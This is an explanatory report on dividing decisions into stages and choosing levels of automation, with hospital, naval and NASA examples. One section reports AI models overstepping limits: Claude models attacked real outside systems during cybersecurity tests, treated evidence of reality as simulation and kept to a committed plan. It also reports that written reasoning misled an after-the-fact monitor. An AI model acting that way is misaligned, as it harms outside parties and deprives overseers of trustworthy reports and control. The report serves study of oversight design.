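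A beginner may need every step of the ladder, but experts take shortcuts from one leg to the other. An experienced coxswain who sees the vessel swing towards a sandbank may recognise an attempt to escape through shallow water and immediately know which course will cut it off. She goes from recognising the situation to a procedure without weighing goals or options. The lowest shortcut runs from alert to execution and covers practised movements, such as correcting for a wave. People can also start partway along the ladder or move backwards. A crew ordered to search a certain area, for example, starts with the task and works back to what they should look for.

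Gary Klein, a psychologist, reached a similar conclusion from more than 150 interviews with experienced decision makers, including fire commanders and tank platoon leaders. They rarely compared options side by side. In one highway accident, a truck had overturned, its ruptured fuel tank was burning, and a passer-by was trying to rescue the driver. The commander expected an explosion and decided to help with the rescue and call for more units and foam. In Klein's model, experts recognise both a typical situation and a typical response to it. If the situation does not match one they know, they look for more information. If they are unsure of the response, they imagine carrying it out, then adjust it or try another.

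Both bodies of evidence depend on people's reports of their own thinking. Workers may not mention a step because they took it without noticing, and people who recall a dramatic incident may leave out options they briefly considered. Rasmussen's 1974 report gives a reason to expect unreported steps. He proposed that people have a slow conscious processor for new problems and a fast one that works mostly below consciousness and handles many signals at once. He needed the fast processor to explain how people recognise faces or drive through heavy traffic, when laboratory tests found that they could handle very little information. The studies therefore show that experts seldom deliberate step by step, but they don't rule out analysis by the fast processor.

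Defenders of stages can reply that the stages describe functions a system must support, not the order in which people think. Naikar makes this argument for the ladder, which analysts use to identify what must be done before they consider strategies and who or what will carry them out. Rasmussen himself wrote that mental activities may not be clearly separated in time. A good display on the patrol boat would let the coxswain act at a glance, but also help a new officer work through each step. The coxswain would need those steps too if she met a kind of craft she had never seen. Klein and his colleagues remained sceptical of drawing thought as a flow diagram, and wrote that such diagrams end up looking like "spaghetti graphs".

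The reply works well for displays, because a coxswain can ignore help she does not need, but less well for function allocation. If the coastguard gives analysis to software and leaves the decision to the coxswain, it splits what she used to do in one step, and she now has to connect the software's conclusion to a response. Boyd's 1996 diagram shows her shortcut as an arrow from orientation to action, which the four-box version omits.

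Even experts sometimes need explicit steps. Klein accepted that people need to compare options when they have time, when others disagree, or when they must justify the choice. A commander who orders a boarding may have to defend it in court by setting out reasons in order, even if nobody followed that order when the decision was made.

### A machine's loop

Most accounts of the OODA loop are about people. Blaha, then at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, drew a second loop for machines so that planners could reason about both in the same terms. The machine loop has the same four stages and arrows. Most of her changes are in the orientation stage, where she replaced three of Boyd's five elements.

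| In a person's orientation | In a machine's orientation |
| --- | --- |
| Genetic heritage | Chip architecture |
| Cultural traditions | Operating system |
| Previous experiences | Machine intelligence, such as trained algorithms and databases |
| New information | New information |
| Analysis and synthesis | Analysis and synthesis |

The other stages differ mainly in speed and reach. A machine can observe as fast as its sensors and connections allow, and may make several decisions in parallel on one pass through the loop. Its options depend on its programming or what it has learned. Blaha expected a machine's actions to affect mostly its own processing and what it displays to its user. That describes a radar well, but the AI systems that Marx and colleagues discuss can carry out decisions that change a company's equipment or suppliers.

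The analogies vary in quality. An operating system sets formats and conventions, as a culture does, but knowing the operating system does little to help us predict how a machine will interpret a blurred image. Machine intelligence matters much more to that interpretation. It is also more like previous experience than the two names suggest, because engineers train such systems on records of past cases.

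Blaha also proposed giving the machine a sixth element, a set of models of its human operator. She describes a future fighter aircraft that monitors more than 1,000 streams of data about its own condition and estimates whether the pilot is short of oxygen or sounds calm. She thinks only machines can have this advantage, because nobody can program a person to reason like a machine. That seems too strong, since the coxswain can learn that the radar tends to lose small boats in heavy rain without being able to run its software in her head.

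Blaha describes two ways to connect a person's loop and a machine's loop. The loops may run separately and exchange messages, as when a patrol boat sends a drone over the horizon and hears from it occasionally. Each treats the other's messages as one more thing to observe, so news can arrive late. Alternatively, the output of one loop may be the direct input of the other. A satellite controller, for example, sees only what machines display about the satellite. Blaha recommends showing such a person the machine's decisions as well as its actions. Her paper is a conceptual proposal, and she did not test whether either arrangement improves performance.

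### The loop as a race

Military planners often use the OODA loop to argue that AI will help them decide faster than an enemy. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021), Owen Daniels of the Institute for Defense Analyses faults both the framework and the planners who use it this way. He argues that planners who talk of outpacing an enemy's loop may assume that the enemy thinks as they do and has similar information. A coastguard crew could make the same mistake by racing to intercept a decoy while a second boat lands elsewhere.

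Daniels also argues that speed can distract from the quality and timing of a decision. A crew gains nothing by reaching the vessel while it is still in waters where they have no authority to board. In war, haste can also be dangerous. He cites a 2020 wargame by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation, and machines responded less well than people might to signals that an opponent wanted to de-escalate.

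Boyd's defenders agree about speed but not about the loop. *Speed versus Quickness*, on the blog Slightly East of New, describes one opponent whose loop is inherently faster but who acts in the wrong direction, and a slower one who understands the situation better and controls events. It suggests that Boyd would say the slower opponent had the "quicker" loop. This fits the 1996 diagram, which emphasizes orientation and includes no measure of time. Still, Boyd himself was interested in speed, so planners did not invent that interest. He came to the loop through air combat, where Daniels says he expected pilots who cycled faster to dominate, and Blaha notes that he often stressed tempo.

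The defence is a weaker answer to Daniels's doubt that the loop scales beyond two pilots in a dogfight. A larger operation involves many people, each with their own loop, and these loops run at different speeds and depend on one another. The patrol boat may need a helicopter crew to confirm what the vessel is and a headquarters to authorise the boarding. Software that plots an interception in one second saves little time if authorisation takes twenty minutes.

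## Where one stage ends and the next begins

If a coastguard promises that its commander will decide whether to intercept a vessel, it has to know where that decision begins. The stage models differ on where that is. Designers can instead use one of four tests to set the boundary.

Under the output test, a new stage begins when the work produces a different kind of thing: first data, then an assessment, then a choice, and finally an effect on the world. Under the inspection test, a new stage begins wherever a person can look at what one step passes to the next. Under the authority test, it begins when authority over the work passes to someone else, and under the reversibility test, it begins when nobody can undo the step any more.

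The tests can give different results for the same task. In an invented example, a hospital program examines a patient's readings at 02:00 and recommends an antibiotic and a dose, without displaying the diagnosis behind them. A physician approves the order at 02:10, and a pharmacist reads it at 02:15. The physician can cancel the order from her desk until the pump starts at 02:30, but after that only the nurse at the bedside can stop the infusion. The drug reaches the vein at 02:35.

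| Test | Where analysis ends | Where the decision ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 02:00, inside the program, between the diagnosis and the recommendation | 02:10, when the recommendation becomes an order |
| Inspection | No boundary, because nobody sees the diagnosis | 02:15, when the pharmacist reads the order |
| Authority | 02:00, after the recommendation, when the physician takes over | 02:30, when control passes to the nurse |
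| Reversibility | No boundary, because staff can still cancel everything | 02:35, when the drug reaches the vein |

The best test depends on the purpose. The output test suits a designer listing functions, because it does not depend on who performs them. Someone placing a safety check needs both the inspection and reversibility tests, since a check is useful only where a person can see something and still change it. An investigator asking who could have stopped an overdose needs the authority test.

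Reversibility is often a matter of degree. A nurse who stops a six-hour infusion after one hour prevents most of the dose but cannot remove what the patient has already received. Delay can be irreversible too. If the physician leaves the 02:00 message unread until morning, the patient loses hours of treatment even though nobody has acted.

### Filters and rankings

Software can settle a question before it reaches the person who is supposed to decide it. In another invented example, a hospital's monitors raise 1,000 alerts overnight. A filter passes 20 of them to a clinician, who picks 10 patients to see immediately. Twelve of the 1,000 alerts come from real emergencies, but the filter removes five of those before the clinician sees them.

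A clinician who judges all 20 alerts perfectly finds seven emergencies. If she judges only ten of them, picked at random, she finds three or four on average. In either case, she can't find the other five emergencies, because they are among the 980 alerts the filter didn't send her.

The alert filter makes no decision under the output test. It takes in alerts and passes on fewer of them, which counts as information acquisition in the four-stage model. The authority test also leaves the decision with the clinician if hospital rules allow only clinicians to choose whom to see. The result of the inspection test depends on whether the hospital keeps the removed alerts where the clinician can read them. Removing an alert may be reversible for some patients and not others, because a nurse on her rounds may not reach them all in time.

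When a filter limits which alerts reach a clinician, the omission is better described as a decision by the person who set the cut-off. Passing on 20 alerts instead of 40 saves the clinician time but raises the risk of missing emergencies, and whoever chose 20 accepted that risk in advance for every patient. This does not make every omission a decision. All instruments leave things out, as a blood pressure cuff does with temperature, and if each omission counted as a decision, there would be no separate stage of gathering information.

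The filter may still be worth having. Without it, a clinician who had time for only ten alerts and picked them at random would find about one emergency every eight nights. The hospital could check the filter by having someone read 100 of the removed alerts, chosen at random. On any one night, this would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five missed emergencies, and over ten similar nights the chance would exceed 99%. The check wouldn't help most of those patients, but the hospital would learn that it needs a different filter.

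Ranking alerts removes none of them, but it can have the same effect as filtering. If the software sorts all 1,000 alerts by urgency and the clinician spends thirty seconds on each, she reaches an emergency ranked 400th after three hours and twenty minutes. More time or staff would solve this problem, but wouldn't help with alerts that a filter has withheld.

Software that sorts alerts by the probability of sepsis is making an assessment, and later tests can show whether it was right. To rank five treatments, the software also has to weigh, for example, a better chance of survival against a risk of kidney damage. Patients differ on how to weigh these, so software that ranks treatments makes part of the choice, and it makes the whole choice if the physician always takes the top-ranked treatment.

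Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, offer a way to describe these cases by asking, for each piece of work, what the activity is, who performs it, and who may turn the result into a consequential decision. They also distinguish formal authority from effective influence. Whoever controls which evidence or options others see can shape a decision without the right to approve it. In the example, the clinician has all the formal authority, but whoever set the filter has much of the influence.

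### Choosing where to look

The filter receives all 1,000 alerts, whereas an AI agent (software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions) may also choose which information to collect. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that this choice "confers decision rights" on the agent. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

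The argument draws on Alberts and Hayes, who describe any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. A commander can reason only from the information she has. An agent that chooses which sources to query determines that information, and so takes over part of the decision. Richard and colleagues add that this often happens without anyone in the organisation explicitly choosing it.

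The paper illustrates the point with an imagined group of warships. An agent maintains a shared picture of the sea around them and queries radar, aircraft, underwater acoustic sensors or allied reports wherever it thinks the picture has gaps. Suppose it sees no gap underwater, doesn't query the acoustic sensors, and so misses a submarine. The commander sees no submarine in the picture and sends a supply ship through. She makes that decision without a fact that would have changed it, because of the agent's earlier choice about which sensors to query.

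Human intelligence officers also choose where to look, but they aren't considered to be in command of the fleet. "Decision rights" therefore seems too strong a term for the agent's effect on the commander, who can still hold the supply ship back or ask for another search. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the agent has formal authority over collecting information and effective influence over what follows. But an officer normally works to a collection plan that the commander can read and question, whereas the agent may change its sources continuously without an order she could review.

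An agent's choice of which sources to query is also harder to check than a filter, because the hospital could sample the alerts its filter removed, but a navy cannot sample readings that nobody requested. The navy could require the agent to log the sources it skipped, or to query certain sources at every update.

An agent can also blur the boundary between gathering and analysing. In the same scenario, it passes the picture from one watch to the next and mixes its own unlabelled inferences with the observations. An officer coming on duty could mistake a predicted position for a radar contact. The output test would separate the two, but the officer can't tell which is which.

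Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mostly from Western military organisations, but they inferred the effects of agents from the agents' properties and did not test any agents. Their scenarios show how authority could shift but not how often it does.

### Control points and shared loops

One response is to place checks between the stages, like the optional controls in the loop that Marx and colleagues propose. They define execution as the step that directly alters the company's world, including its equipment, suppliers, customer relations and staff. A control between decision and execution can therefore stop a bad choice before it causes damage that a later control could only find and limit.

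How useful the later control is depends on the task. In Marx and colleagues' car factory example, when the factory introduces a new type of part, the software goes on judging the paint and sorting the parts while a person checks its work. This is reasonable because a worker can take a good part back out of the reject bin. In their other example, choosing the site of a new factory, a check after construction has begun would come much too late. They applied their proposal to these two cases but did not test it.

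Neither control would have found the five missed emergencies. An alert triggers the loop, so when the filter removes one, no decision or execution follows for anyone to check. The hospital could give removals their own control, but it would first have to recognise that removing an alert is a decision.

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) instead describes the person and the machine as sharing one control loop with three functions. Input builds a picture of the current state, reference supplies the goals and methods for judging that state, and output acts to close the gap between the state and the goals. A technician regulating an oven reads the thermometer, keeps a target temperature in mind and turns a dial. An automatic controller performs the same functions, and in the shared loop the technician and the controller can both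 contribute to each one.

In emergency care, an algorithm might predict from health records what resources a patient will need, while the staff know that he doesn't speak the local language and will need an interpreter. A table that assigned "gathering information" to only one of them would leave out what the other contributed. Schrills and Franke ask whether the two together have enough correct information, whether their aims and methods conflict, and whether each can act usefully on the result.

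Each function can also contain smaller loops. A writing assistant that searches the web for background is still gathering input, but it has to decide when it has searched enough. Where the boundary falls therefore depends partly on scale. Someone writing an article can count the whole search as input, while someone examining the search would count stopping it as a decision that affected everything after it. The agent in the naval scenario made this kind of smaller decision when it left the acoustic sensors alone.

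The model is less helpful for catching such errors. In a shared loop, the person or the machine corrects poor input after detecting that something is missing, but the clinician with 20 alerts has no reason to suspect that five emergencies are missing. Schrills and Franke present their model as a conceptual framework that still needs validation.

### When one system performs every stage

General-purpose AI can gather information, analyse it, choose and act in a single run. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2026), a June commentary from a Clemson University laboratory, describes generative AI as automating all four stages at once. According to the commentary, researchers established the classic effects of automation with trained operators in limited fields. It is not yet known whether the same effects hold for untrained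 people who use AI for almost anything.

They call the last stage "action specification", which differs from carrying the action out. A chatbot that drafts a letter to a landlord has specified an action, but the tenant still has to send the letter and can read it first. An agent with access to her email can also send it. In both cases, the AI may have looked up the law, interpreted the lease and chosen to threaten legal action without showing her any of these steps. The stages still exist on the output test, and a log may record them, but on the inspection test they exist only if somebody builds in a point where a person can stop the process and check the work.

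Approval can come at each step, at the end, or only before irreversible steps. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to review last night's blood tests for 200 patients and arrange follow-up. For one patient, it reads last year's normal potassium result instead of last night's dangerous one. It concludes that he is well, closes his file and sends him a letter saying so.

A person who approves each step could catch the mistake where it happens by noticing the date beside the result. But if the agent takes forty steps per patient, she would have 8,000 steps to approve, which would take more than 22 hours at ten seconds each. She will probably start approving without looking. Richard and colleagues argue that when people approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision, and they advise recording how often people reject the system's recommendations and why.

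Approval at the end takes less work. The reviewer can catch a letter that contradicts itself or recommends something absurd before it goes out. She would probably miss this mistaken all-clear, because it looks like a correct one unless she reopens the blood results. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) describes the general problem that users who once produced the work now evaluate it, often with little context and in volumes too large to evaluate properly. A final check also comes too late to prevent harm done along the way. Richard and colleagues give the examples of an agent that uses the wrong tool or causes an irreversible side effect before reaching an acceptable answer.

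If staff approve only the irreversible steps, they have more time for each approval. The agent could read results and close files without approval, since staff can reopen a file, but would have to stop for approval before sending a letter. Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for costly or risky ones. They consider an approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and has real power to refuse. The reviewer would therefore need to see the blood result and its date beside the letter.

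However, if the clinic writes only to patients who need treatment, the agent sends this man nothing, so no irreversible step takes place and nobody reviews his case. The clinic would have to either require approval before a file is closed or check a sample of closed files.

Somebody also has to define which steps are irreversible. If the agent classifies its own steps, a misunderstanding that leads it to take a harmful action may also lead it to classify that action as harmless. Richard and colleagues describe software that instead checks each proposed action against fixed rules and blocks violations. But such rules can treat very different actions alike. In another of their scenarios, an agent proposes moving two military units. One is a maintenance unit changing areas, and the other is protecting the main force, which would lose its cover an hour before its attack. A rule about "reassigning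 a unit" would block both moves or allow both.

### An error that appeared only as action

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had fictional targets and instructions stating that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In each run, they alternated between reasoning and acting for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human turn in between.

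Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation despite strong evidence against this. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result from the run by itself, and they labelled 79% of the results as likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Nobody was reading its interpretation, so the error had no visible effect until the model acted against real systems. A fresh reviewer at each step might have caught the error, since the separate copies did so well without the preceding context.

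Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional company. A check on whether the model knew its surroundings were real would not have caught this mistake. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

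In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. That account fits a stage model neatly. In it, a faulty analysis led to a decision that would have been reasonable if the analysis had been right. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and instead attributed their behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task.

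In replays of the Mythos 5 run, correcting the model's analysis was not enough to correct its decision, which supports the change. When the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But with that evidence, it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from following its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

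The decision may also have influenced the analysis. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the AI model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers, but within about 200 further actions the figure fell to around 15%. In a stage model, the choice follows from the assessment, but here the AI model seems to have adjusted its later assessments to fit a choice it had already made. Anthropic could not establish exactly why. The company relied heavily on other AI models to classify the answers, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR.

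Anthropic also tested which of its automatic checks would have worked. A check that examines each proposed action before it takes effect would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those of an internal research model in a third incident. Another check, which reviews the record afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Richard and colleagues cite a related experiment in which changing an agent's reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rates of AI judges by up to 90%.

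Removing the reasoning does not work in every case, however. The same after-the-fact check caught the internal model's incident only because that model's reasoning described the harm it was causing. A reviewer could look at the actions and their results, form a view of what happened, and only then read the model's explanation.

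## Choosing how much to automate at each stage

After dividing a task into stages, designers must choose how much of each stage to automate. Most of their methods for doing this go back to research on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked the ways an operator and a computer could share control. Sheridan's 1992 version of the scale has ten levels.

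| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries out its suggestion |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the person only if she asks |
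| 9 | Acts, then informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Proud and colleagues noticed that the scale covers two questions. Levels 2 to 4 concern who makes the decision, and levels 5 to 9 concern how to execute it. If a hospital's decision aid moves from level 3 to level 4, the physician sees one drug instead of a few. If it moves from level 7 to level 8, the choice of drug works as before, but she now has to ask to find out what the machine did.

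The split isn't exact, since a physician who approves a suggestion at level 5 still makes the final choice. But it helps explain why some ordinary systems don't fit on the scale. For example, a program could list every suitable drug, let the physician pick one, and then send the order to the pump automatically. The decision is at level 2, but the scale includes automatic execution only for the computer's own suggestions. The scale also has no levels for collecting or analysing information, so it can't describe the filter that hid 980 of a night's 1,000 alerts from a clinician. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed both gaps by giving each of their four stages its own level.

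### Testing a proposed level

The four-stage model comes with a procedure for choosing levels of automation. Designers first propose which stages to automate and how far. They then consider how the proposal would affect the people in the system, including their mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and adjust the levels if the effects are bad. Next they consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. They repeat the process until the design is acceptable.

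Suppose a hospital proposes automatic diagnosis of sepsis and level 6 for the choice of drug, so that an order goes through unless a physician objects within a minute. This would save physicians a lot of work, but they might no longer know which drugs their patients are getting, they might stop reading the orders after a few months of good ones, and junior doctors would get little practice at choosing doses. Lowering the decision stage to level 4 would solve most of these problems but bring back most of the work. The hospital would then consider how much harm errors could do. The wrong antibiotic can kill a patient with an allergy, while the wrong laxative rarely does much harm, so the hospital might choose level 4 for antibiotics and level 6 for laxatives. On the next round, it would have to ask whether physicians can keep track of two arrangements.

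The criteria affect one another. Greater reliability is a reason to automate more, but it also encourages complacency. The procedure also includes no rule for weighing lost skill against hours of saved work, so two competent teams could follow it and choose different levels of automation.

The FAA's design standard is stricter, allowing designers to automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance in the task. Read literally, this rule would forbid almost all automation, because automating a function reduces human involvement in it.

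### Comparing expected costs

For one kind of function, detecting a failure and responding to it, designers can put the trade-off into numbers. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare a person with a machine by expected value. The designer needs to know how often each would miss a real failure and how often each would raise a false alarm. She also needs the probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right responses, which are the same whoever does the job. If she counts costs relative to a correct response, the expected cost per case is

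*p* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

where *p* is the probability of a failure, *m* the probability of missing it, *M* the cost of a miss, *f* the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and *F* the cost of that false alarm. She works this out for the person and for the machine, and chooses the lower figure.

A hypothetical hospital is choosing whether a nurse or an automatic cut-off should stop infusion pumps that run too fast. One infusion in 1,000 has this fault. The nurse misses 20% of the faults and needlessly stops 0.5% of normal infusions. The cut-off misses 5% of the faults but needlessly stops 3% of normal infusions. In the table, each needless stop counts as one unit of harm.

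| Per 100,000 infusions | Nurse | Cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults missed, out of 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Needless stops | about 500 | about 3,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 units | about 2,500 | about 3,500 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 500 units | about 10,500 | about 5,500 |

The cut-off is the better choice if a missed fault is more than about 167 times as bad as a needless stop. Nobody can say exactly how much worse a missed overdose is than an interrupted infusion, but the hospital only has to judge whether it is more than 167 times as bad. If the pumps were older and one infusion in 100 ran too fast, that threshold would fall to about 17. So even with the same nurse and the same cut-off, the better choice could differ between two wards.

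Sheridan and Parasuraman's method also works for comparing different modes of automation. The hospital could add a third column for a cut-off that sounds an alarm and waits for the nurse. It would have to measure how well the nurse and the alarm work together, because it can't tell this from their separate scores. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. For example, a hospital might refuse any arrangement that misses more than one fault in ten, however many needless stops it avoids.

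*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the level of automation. It combines the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a decision aid recommends a dangerous dose in 50 of 10,000 orders. If a physician must approve each order and misses 30% of these errors, 15 patients receive a dangerous dose, compared with 40 if the physician has only a minute to veto and misses 80%. Halving the software's errors would reduce the 40 to 20, which is still more than the 15 when approval is required.

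This calculation assumes that harm occurs only when a failure reaches execution. This is true of an overdose but not of a missed diagnosis, where the patient suffers because the system did nothing. The calculation also assumes that the level of automation does not change how often the system fails, which is reasonable if the software makes the same recommendations whether or not anyone reviews them.

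### When skill changes after the comparison

A one-off comparison treats the nurse's miss rate as fixed, but if Bainbridge is right about unused skills, it will rise once the cut-off does her job. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a model of this problem. A check draws on three independent sources: some baseline evidence, a person's skill applied over a number of inspection steps, and an automated checker that may be working or disrupted. Each source adds to the total precision *I*, and the probability of missing an error is

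Φ(*a* − *b*√*I*)

where *b* is the size of the error, *a* depends on how many false alarms the designer will accept, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

In an example with invented values, the size of the error is 1, the false alarm rate is 5% (so *a* is about 1.645) and the baseline evidence is 1. The checker contributes 15 when it works and nothing when disrupted. The person's contribution starts at 9 and falls to 3 as she loses practice.

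| Errors missed | Checker working | Checker disrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practised person (9) | 0.04% | 6% |
| Out-of-practice person (3) | 0.3% | 36% |

While the checker works, the loss of skill is almost unnoticeable, because the pair still catch more than 99% of errors. When the checker fails, the person misses six times as many errors as someone in practice would. A hospital that ran its comparison in normal conditions could therefore conclude that practice sessions were a waste of money. The real situation may be worse than in the model, which treats the person's evidence as independent of the checker's. Someone who tends to accept whatever the checker reports adds much less than the model assumes.

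### NASA's tool

Few designers have miss rates for functions that haven't been built. Proud and colleagues had this problem in 2003, when they were developing flight-management software for NASA's planned Orbital Space Plane. Controllers on the ground had made most of the decisions in the Apollo and Space Shuttle programmes, and the engineers wanted to move some of this work to computers. They could not find a standard method for deciding how much to move, so they wrote one that uses structured expert judgment instead of measured error rates.

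The team first divided the software into functions and assigned each to a stage of the OODA loop. Their sample results list 137 functions. They wrote a separate eight-level scale for each stage. At levels 1 and 2 the person does most of the work, at levels 3 to 5 the computer works with the person's involvement, and at levels 6 to 8 it works independently while the person sees less and can override less. On the act scale, for instance, the computer waits for approval at level 3. It gives the person a fixed time to veto at level 4 and a time that depends on the situation at level 5. At level 6 it acts first, then informs the person and lets them override the action.

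Designers, programmers and operators then fill in a form about each function. The version for decide functions has 35 questions, most of them answered on a five-point scale from low to high. The first half concerns trust, including how likely an unforeseen situation is, whether programmers can finish the code in time, and how easily a person can understand how the function works. The second half concerns cost and benefit, with questions about the time available for a response, the danger to the crew, the expected lines of code and how boring the task would be for a person. A "high" answer favours more automation on some questions and less on others, which makes it harder to choose answers that produce a desired result.

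A spreadsheet turns the answers into two limits: the highest level of automation that people would trust and the level with the best ratio of cost to benefit. The engineers originally combined everything into one score, but they split it because a cheap and capable system is no use if its operators don't trust it, and a system they do trust may cost more than it is worth. The team takes the lower limit and looks it up on the scale for that stage.

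The sample results include four functions for a pad abort, which gets the crew away from a rocket that fails before lift-off. The last column shows the level, rounded down to stay within both limits.

| Function | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Lower limit | What the scale describes at that level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor (observe) | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 | Level 4: the computer shows all the data and highlights what is relevant |
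| Evaluate (orient) | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 | Level 5: the computer predicts and interprets, and a person follows its interpretation in case of trouble |
| Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 | Level 5: the computer ranks the options and shows all its results and reasons |
| Execute (act) | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 | Level 6: the computer acts, informs the person and accepts an override afterwards |

Trust limits how far the team can automate the first three functions, while the limit for the last depends on cost and benefit. To automate monitoring further, the team could first build users' trust through test projects and education. This carries some risk, because education might make people trust the software more without making it more reliable.

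The four levels also have to make sense together. At level 5 the computer shows people its reasons for recommending an abort, but at level 6 it doesn't wait for them to read those reasons. Overriding the abort does little good once the crew are on their way off the rocket. So the computer has effective control over the abort, even though the decision function scored lower than the execution function. That may well be right when a rocket is about to explode, but the team would notice it only by considering the levels together.

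Proud and colleagues report that decide functions tended to come out least automated in each phase of flight. They explain that people have made most of the decisions in NASA's human spaceflight programme, so automating decisions requires the biggest leap in trust. Their sample results support this only if we leave out the observe functions. Across all 137 functions, the lower limits average about 4.0 for observe, 4.6 for decide, 5.0 for orient and 5.5 for act. All but one of the 30 observe functions have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, which suggests that the scoring method produced the figure, rather than anything particular to those functions. The form also partly causes the low result for decisions, because one of its questions is how autonomously a spacecraft has performed the function before. A function that people have always performed will score low on that question, however well a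 computer could do it.

The scores were still uncalibrated in 2003, so a 5 from the questionnaire did not necessarily correspond to level 5 on the scale. The engineers advised using them mainly to see which functions might suit more automation than others. Comparing scores between stages is even less reliable, because a 5 for acting involves different costs and training from a 5 for orienting. The engineers also wanted to average the answers of several people with different backgrounds, since personal bias could affect the result.

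### Mixed levels on uncrewed boats

In *Designing by Degree* (2026), van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO later adapted NASA's scales for naval surveillance with uncrewed boats. They named each level and marked whether it leaves the person in, on or out of the loop. They then built one interface for level 4, "task delegation", in which the system proposes tasks and the operator selects among them, and another for level 6, "goal delegation", in which the operator sets goals and the system generates and carries out the tasks.

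Two experts in naval operations tried two interfaces with different levels of automation in a scenario that began calmly and ended with an acute threat. They had no clear overall preference and saw strengths in each level in different situations. The researchers therefore designed a third interface that mixed the levels, and two more experts evaluated it.

In the mixed design, the system gathers and filters information at level 6, but the operator can call up the details. It suggests what a detected object might be, with reasons, and she can still look at the unfiltered data. It ranks possible actions (level 4), and she can overrule the ranking or create her own. The system carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats out of one another's way. It is supposed to wait for her approval before taking actions that are safety-critical or could escalate a confrontation.

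The experts' preferences varied by stage, which is a good reason to test mixed levels of automation further. But four people's opinions of prototype interfaces don't show that operators would make better decisions with them, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that their claims for the mixed design still need a full evaluation. They also note that operators using it may lose track of which mode a boat is in, or rely too much on the system's early interpretation and intervene too late.

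### When silence counts as consent

The TNO design has a mode for dangerous actions called "human-approved execution", in which the system acts if the operator explicitly approves or if a visible countdown ends without a veto. NASA's scale separates these two conditions, with approval at level 3 and a veto window at level 4. MITRE, a US research organisation, also defines one mode in which the person must concur and another in which she can only veto. Designers can lock the TNO system's most critical tasks into the "human-approved" mode for the whole mission, but the system can still carry them out without explicit approval if nobody vetoes them before the countdown ends.

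The difference matters most when the operator is busy. Suppose two boats send her requests at the same time to block a suspicious vessel's path, each with a 30-second countdown, and she needs 25 seconds to judge each one. She answers the first in time. She would need until 50 seconds to judge the second, but that boat acts at 30. A log that records both actions as "human-approved" would be wrong about the second, and wouldn't show whether she had agreed with it or never seen it.

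A veto window gives a person real authority only if it is long enough for her to notice the request, understand it, decide and press the button while doing her other work. A window that depends on the situation, as at NASA's level 5, could allow more time for harder questions. It could also become shorter in an emergency, when she has the most requests to answer.

Veto windows are still useful where waiting is more dangerous than acting. Designers can apply the expected-cost comparison to requests that nobody answers in time. Suppose the system's recommendations are right 95 times out of 100. Over 100 unanswered requests, always acting would produce five wrong moves, while never acting would miss 95 right ones. Acting is therefore the better default unless a wrong move is more than 19 times as bad as a missed one. That is almost certainly not the case when a boat's system recommends turning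 away from a collision. It could easily be the case when the system recommends firing a warning shot near what might be a fishing vessel, and the system should then do nothing without an answer. There may be a safer option, such as following the vessel at a distance until the operator is free.

### Whether one ladder of levels is useful

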